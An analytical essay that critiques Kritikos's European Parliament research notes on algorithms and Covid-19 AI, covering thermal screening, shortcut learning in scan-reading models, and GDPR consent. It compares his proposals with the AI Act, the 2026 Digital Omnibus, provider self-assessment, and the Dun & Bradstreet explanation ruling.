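In the thermal-imaging note, Kritikos writes that AI can help cameras achieve "accurate temperature screening of up to 95 %". He then reports that the EU's aviation safety agency, its disease control agency and the WHO had concluded that thermal screening of passengers was a "high-cost, low-efficiency measure". He does not explain how both statements can be true, or why he calls the same technology "inexpensive" in the introduction.

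He also doesn't say what the 95% measures. If it applies to both sensitivity (the share of people with a fever whom the camera flags) and specificity (the share of people without a fever whom it lets pass), and 100 of 10,000 travellers have a fever, the camera would flag 95 of them. It would also flag 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 people. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, would be correct.

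Fever is also a poor sign of infection, as Kritikos acknowledges. Some infected people have no symptoms, are at an early stage, or have taken medicine to lower their temperature. Eva's results suggest that perhaps 20 of the 10,000 travellers would be infected. If half of them had a fever, the camera would flag about 10 infected people and miss the other 10. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be for someone with the virus.

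So a camera can be 95% accurate at detecting fever and still do little to stop Covid-19. The second temperature check that Kritikos recommends would clear most of the 495 people wrongly flagged, but it would not find the infected travellers the camera missed.

False alarms also make his warning about surveillance more serious. Kritikos reports that some authorities could use security cameras to trace the earlier movements of a person who registered a high temperature. In the example above, about five out of six people traced this way would have no fever. National regulators disagreed about temperature checks. Kritikos describes positions ranging from a ban on using cameras to sort people to permission under certain conditions. *The COVID-19 Pandemic as a Stress Test on the Right to Protection* reports that the Greek authority explicitly allowed employers to measure the temperature of people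 coming in.

Kritikos asks whether the checks count as automated processing under Article 2(5) of the GDPR, but Article 2 has only four paragraphs. He probably meant the separate data protection regulation for EU institutions, whose Article 2(5) covers this point.

### Scan readers and their shortcuts

Kritikos (2020), in *What if artificial intelligence in medical imaging could accelerate Covid-19 treatment?*, writes that AI could process a CT scan of the lungs in as little as 10 seconds, while a doctor reading it unaided might need up to 15 minutes. Hospitals could then identify suspected cases sooner and decide which patients needed urgent care.

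Kritikos warned that developers were relying too much on small public datasets and lacked representative images and standard procedures for testing their models. He also noted that Covid-19 can look like other kinds of viral pneumonia on a scan, and that small differences between scanning techniques could bias a model.

Research soon confirmed these concerns. Roberts and colleagues, in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), searched for papers published between 1 January and 3 October 2020 on models that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose Covid-19 or predict its course. They found 2,212 studies, kept 415 after an initial screening and reviewed the 61 that passed a quality check. None of the models was of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods, biases or both. The review does not cover every commercial product,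 so it does not settle whether the approved Belgian tool that Kritikos mentions worked. But it does show that high accuracy reported in a 2020 paper did not justify using a model in a hospital.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined models that seemed to detect Covid-19 accurately in chest X-rays and found that they relied on features unrelated to the disease. If the images of infected patients come mostly from one hospital and the other images from another, a model can score well by learning to tell the hospitals apart. It will then fail at a third hospital, where those features don't indicate who is infected.

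The preprint by DeGrave and colleagues, which came out eleven weeks before the imaging note, complicates Kritikos's call for large and diverse datasets from certified sources. More images won't help if the infected and uninfected patients still come from different places. The researchers warn that even a test on outside data may not reveal the problem, possibly because the outside data contain the same shortcut.

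Careful selection of images seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used programs that each test for one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a program can separate Covid-19 images from the others better than chance, a diagnostic model could exploit the same difference. The programs found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This supports Kritikos's demand for well-curated data more than his demand for large amounts.

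Imaging AI has since done much better in breast screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that in a randomised Swedish trial, AI support raised sensitivity by 6.7 percentage points and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, without a significant rise in false positives.

### Consent and liability

Kritikos also makes two misleading claims about EU law in the imaging note. The first is that the GDPR requires developers to get patients' explicit consent before using their scans to build an algorithm, and again before designing and training each new version.

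Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, and explicit consent is only one of the ten exceptions in Article 9(2). Others cover medical care, public health and scientific research, subject to conditions and safeguards. In April 2020 the European Data Protection Board issued Guidelines 03/2020 on health research during the pandemic, under which consent is one possible legal basis and national laws on public health or research are another. Kritikos knew about the exceptions, because in his March note he had asked for the public-health exceptions to be interpreted strictly.

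The GDPR does not tie consent to a software version. Consent covers a purpose, so a patient who agrees to the use of a scan for developing a Covid-19 detector may already have agreed to its use for the second version. A developer who wants to use the scan for something else needs new consent or another legal basis. Member States can add their own conditions for health data, so hospitals in some countries may still need consent. But a general duty to renew consent would have worsened another problem Kritikos raised, unrepresentative datasets, because patients who were too ill to answer or hard to reach would have dropped out of them.

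The same assumption appears in the note on passenger forms, where Kritikos asks how travellers can give informed consent when the form is mandatory. They generally can't, because consent under the GDPR must be freely given. A government that requires the form needs a different legal basis, such as a public-health law. MEPs would have done better to ask whether that law limited who could use the data and for how long.

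The second claim is that a radiologist could be liable under the EU Medical Devices Regulation for departing from an AI system's diagnosis. The regulation mainly governs how manufacturers test, certify and monitor their products. Its compensation provision covers damage from defective devices, and no rule in the regulation penalises a doctor for departing from a device's result. Negligence is a matter of national law. A court could count it against a radiologist that they ignored an AI warning, or that they accepted a plainly wrong result.

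A radiologist who believed Kritikos's version would have a reason to agree with the software even when the scan suggested otherwise. In 2020, models could mistake a hospital's equipment for a disease, so patients needed radiologists who were willing to overrule the software.

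## What the notes asked of the EU and what the law now requires

Most of Kritikos's regulatory proposals come at the end of the November 2018 note on algorithms. He writes that algorithmic impact assessments, structured studies of how a system may affect people, "could" help to examine an algorithm's ethics, and that audits "may need to become a legal requirement". The GDPR requires that people get "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and he writes that this rule "may pave the way" for practical ethics. He is firmest in the closing lines, where he writes that algorithms should remain under human oversight and control and respond to complaints of bias. In the pandemic notes, he also proposes limits on emergency surveillance and again calls for impact assessments.

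The audit proposal is the most detailed. Kritikos wanted ethics committees, accreditation bodies and certification agencies to carry out the audits and to consider whether it is legitimate to use an algorithm at all in settings such as sentencing or lethal weapons. He is less clear about which systems need an audit. In one sentence he would require it for "any systems of this kind", but a few lines later he writes of "highly sensitive and/or safety-critical" uses and suspected violations of rights. His opening examples, Airbnb and Uber, would need an audit under the first wording but probably not under the second.

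In the note, Kritikos does not specify which authority would receive the audits, who would pay for them or what the penalty would be for skipping one. He also leaves out two existing GDPR requirements. Under Article 35, organisations must assess the impact on people before using personal data for extensive automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions. Article 22 gives many people who face a fully automated decision the right to have a human step in. An MEP who knew this could have asked what those articles fail to cover. For example, no outsider has to check the impact assessment unless the organisation finds a high risk it cannot reduce.

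### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act has a provision for nearly every item on Kritikos's list, but the EU has postponed several of the most important ones. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, which include credit, hiring, policing, border control and courts. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

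| Proposal | Note and firmness | Closest legal provision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | November 2018: "could"; December 2020: called for | AI Act, Article 27; GDPR, Article 35 | Article 27 starts in December 2027; the GDPR duty applies |
| Audits by outside bodies | November 2018: "may need to become" law | AI Act, Article 43; Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Article 43 applies on paper; platform audits apply |
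| Human oversight | November 2018: "should" | AI Act, Article 14 | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Response to bias complaints | November 2018: "should" | AI Act, Article 85 | Applies, but only to duties already in force |
| Explanation of a decision's logic | November 2018: "may pave the way" | GDPR, Article 15; AI Act, Article 86 | The GDPR right applies; the reach of Article 86 is unclear |
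| Limits on emergency surveillance | March 2020: proposed | AI Act, Article 5 | Applies, but covers only some surveillance |

Kritikos wrote in 2018 that nobody could certify algorithms properly, partly because there were no standards to certify them against. Eight years later, the EU gave missing standards as a reason for the postponement. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to develop standards for high-risk AI. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

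Articles 43, 85 and 86 were not postponed, but they depend on provisions that were. Article 43 sets out how companies must check a high-risk system against requirements that do not yet apply. Under Article 85, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, which enforces it. But a job applicant who suspects that a hiring tool is biased can't yet claim that its maker has broken a duty on data quality or oversight, and would do better to rely on discrimination or data protection law.

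Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them, but it is less clear when this right starts to apply. The EU also postponed Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, so a company could argue that the right covers no systems before December 2027, and a court may have to settle the question.

If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the new dates, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could buy a credit-scoring model in November 2027 and keep using it without having to follow those rules, unless the model's design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply.

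The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. New bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, followed on 2 December 2026. The ban relevant to emergency surveillance covers live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for cases such as missing persons and imminent threats to life. It would probably not stop a health authority from running such a system. It also does not cover searching recorded footage for people who have broken quarantine, which the law treats as high-risk.

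Article 46 of the Act also lets a national authority temporarily allow a high-risk system into use before its assessment is complete. The authority needs exceptional reasons, including the protection of life and health, so the exception could apply in the emergencies that worried Kritikos.

A system like Greece's Eva would be high-risk under the new rules if it were introduced after December 2027, because Annex III includes AI that public authorities use to assess the health risk of people entering a country. Before first using it, the government would have to carry out an assessment under Article 27, describing who might be harmed, how officials would oversee the system and what they would do if something went wrong. Article 27 mostly covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, along with users of credit-scoring and some insurance systems. An ordinary private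 employer that uses AI to sort job applications does not have to do this assessment.

### Companies that check their own systems

Kritikos wanted someone other than the developer to examine sensitive systems. For most of those in Annex III, the AI Act leaves the examination to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Under *Article 43*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers of Annex III systems outside biometrics follow an internal procedure "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", meaning an independent certifier.

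Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the procedure's three steps. First, a provider confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's rules. It then examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and oversight. Finally, it confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

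Biometric systems such as facial recognition may need an outside certifier, though a provider that has fully applied harmonised standards can choose to assess itself. AI in regulated products follows the rules for those products. So software that reads lung scans will usually get an outside check because it is a medical device, while credit-scoring software or a European version of COMPAS will not.

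COMPAS also shows why it matters who checks a tool for bias. The Act requires providers to look for biases that could lead to discrimination, but it does not specify whether to test for equal predictive value or equal error rates. A provider could test for equal predictive value, the measure Northpointe relied on, and record a pass even if the tool wrongly flagged one group twice as often as another. An independent auditor might choose the same measure, but would not be selling the tool.

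EU lawmakers justify this arrangement in the Act's recitals by saying that professional certifiers have experience mainly in product safety, so outside assessment should start on a limited scale. Regulators can still demand a provider's documentation and impose fines later, and the Commission can extend outside assessment to more Annex III systems without a new law. That is a fair argument for the first few years. But many people who are refused a loan or a job will never suspect the software, and a regulator who inspects a system after complaints arrive is too late for those the system has already refused.

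The closest match to Kritikos's audits is in another law, the Digital Services Act. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The Omnibus made these audits and the platforms' own risk assessments the starting point for checking AI built into such services. The auditors check whether a platform complies with the Digital Services Act, not whether it is legitimate to use an algorithm for a given purpose, and they have no role in banks, courts or hospitals.

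Outside auditors may also have trouble getting the data they need. To make ProPublica's comparison of error rates, an auditor has to know each defendant's race, which the GDPR treats as especially sensitive data. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added to the AI Act, allows companies to use such data to find and correct bias when no other data will do, but one condition is that no other party may receive or access it. An auditor relying on this article alone would apparently have to depend on the company being audited to run the tests.

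### A €10 phone contract and a trade secret

In 2018 Kritikos noted that intellectual property rights might limit how much a company has to reveal about an algorithm's logic, but he did not say who would decide that limit. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which arose from a dispute in Vienna.

A mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. Yet the information the agency sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. Its only explanation was that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". When Austria's data protection authority ordered it to explain the logic behind the check, the agency replied that this was a trade secret.

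An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had broken the GDPR, but the Vienna authorities refused to enforce the decision. CK went to another court, which asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so CK could check whether the agency had applied the same rule to everyone.

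The Court of Justice took a different approach, holding that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in concise and plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand them. A company cannot avoid the duty by pointing to the complexity of its system.

The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how much the result would have changed if the data had been different. For example, an agency could tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She would learn which fact counted against her and could correct it if it was wrong. A competitor would learn little about the formula from one such statement, but someone who collected thousands might be able to reconstruct part of it.

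If a company claims that the explanation contains a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores the expert wanted. Austria had a rule that generally denied access that would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not permit this, because a country cannot decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

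Trade secrets can therefore limit an explanation, but a company cannot set that limit alone. The ruling requires case-by-case decisions, which are slow. More than five years passed between the 2019 decision and the 2025 judgment, and the judges in Vienna still had to determine what CK would receive. An explanation of her score also could not show whether the agency rejected one group more often than another. Finding that out would require comparing many people's results, as an auditor does.

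The GDPR right applies to fully automated decisions, including some in which a lender relies heavily on another company's score. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person uses the system's output, as when a judge consults a risk score. Researchers writing for AlgoSoc, a Dutch programme on algorithms and society, still expect Article 86 to have limited practical effect. It covers only high-risk systems and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

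### Did the notes influence the law?

There is some reason to suspect that the notes influenced the law. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not include the rights impact assessment, the right to complain or the right to an explanation. The Parliament, which Kritikos had advised, added all three to its negotiating position in 2023. But he had left two years earlier, and MEPs had also encountered the same ideas from many other sources.

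Several of these proposals were older than the note. *Navigating the AI frontier* (Chiappetta, 2023) reviews scholars who had proposed audits, impact assessments and ways to challenge biased results, including the mathematician Cathy O'Neil in 2016. Kritikos's note mentions ORCAA, the auditing company O'Neil founded, among the firms already offering to certify algorithms.

STOA also published two much longer studies in 2019, both managed by Kritikos. In *Understanding algorithmic decision-making*, Castelluccia and Le Métayer recommended carrying out impact assessments before using systems that could seriously affect people. In *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency*, Koene and colleagues proposed impact assessments for public bodies and a dedicated regulator. The studies came out four and five months after the note, so the researchers had probably started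 work before Kritikos wrote it, and he may well have taken ideas from their projects. An MEP drafting an amendment would have found more to use in either study than in the note.

The Commission's expert group on AI has a better-documented claim to have influenced the AI Act than the notes do. Its April 2019 ethics guidelines listed human oversight among seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and the Act's recitals refer to the guidelines by name. The Parliament's October 2020 resolution included a draft regulation, with national supervisory authorities and a European certificate of ethical compliance. Consumer groups also lobbied, and BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) claims that the organisation "successfully called for" Article 86.

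With so many people asking for similar things, the resemblance between the note and the law proves little.

Chiappetta studied two of the 30 hearings held by the Parliament's special committee on AI, which sat from 2020 to 2022, and concluded that the MEPs' understanding of AI was limited. Some spoke of AI as if it were sentient. But like Kritikos, the MEPs recognised bias and favoured regulation. Two hearings are a small sample, however, and Chiappetta did not ask what the MEPs had read.

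### Too many rules, or too few?

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus postponed the problem without fixing it. The same criticism applies to the 2018 note, because an audit of "any systems of this kind" would cost a small firm money even if its software only sorted holiday rentals.

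EU lawmakers concede part of this in the recitals to the Omnibus. They accept that compliance was more burdensome than expected, but blame late standards and slow preparation by national governments. If they are right, much of the cost comes from uncertainty about how to comply, and clear standards would reduce it. In *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*, a study for the Parliament, Evas (2020) adds that common EU rules could boost the internal market. A company would then face one set of rules instead of 27. This is a good argument for common rules, although firms that sell in only one country would benefit less from them, and it doesn't justify every rule in the Act.

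Other critics have the opposite worry, that talk of ethics lets governments and companies put off binding law. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the Commission's expert group, complained in 2019 that the group had weakened its "red lines" for AI and called the result "ethics washing". Kritikos ended the November 2018 note by asking for a "general ethical framework", but did not say whether it would be binding. In June 2020, Kritikos (2020) described a "snowballing adoption" of AI ethics principles and guidelines by national governments.

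In his defence, Kritikos did not treat ethics as a substitute for law. He raised the possibility of compulsory audits in 2018, and *Artificial Intelligence ante portas* (Kritikos, 2019) discussed reshaping the legal framework because existing law was poorly suited to opaque, self-learning machines. The expert group's guidelines did not delay legislation for long either, since the Commission proposed the AI Act two years after they appeared. Missing standards have caused more of the recent delay than ethical debate has.

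Still, the critics are right that a legal right helps a person with a complaint more than an ethical principle does. CK could take Dun & Bradstreet to court because the GDPR gave her a right to information. With only an ethical principle of transparency, she could have asked the agency for an explanation, but it could have refused.
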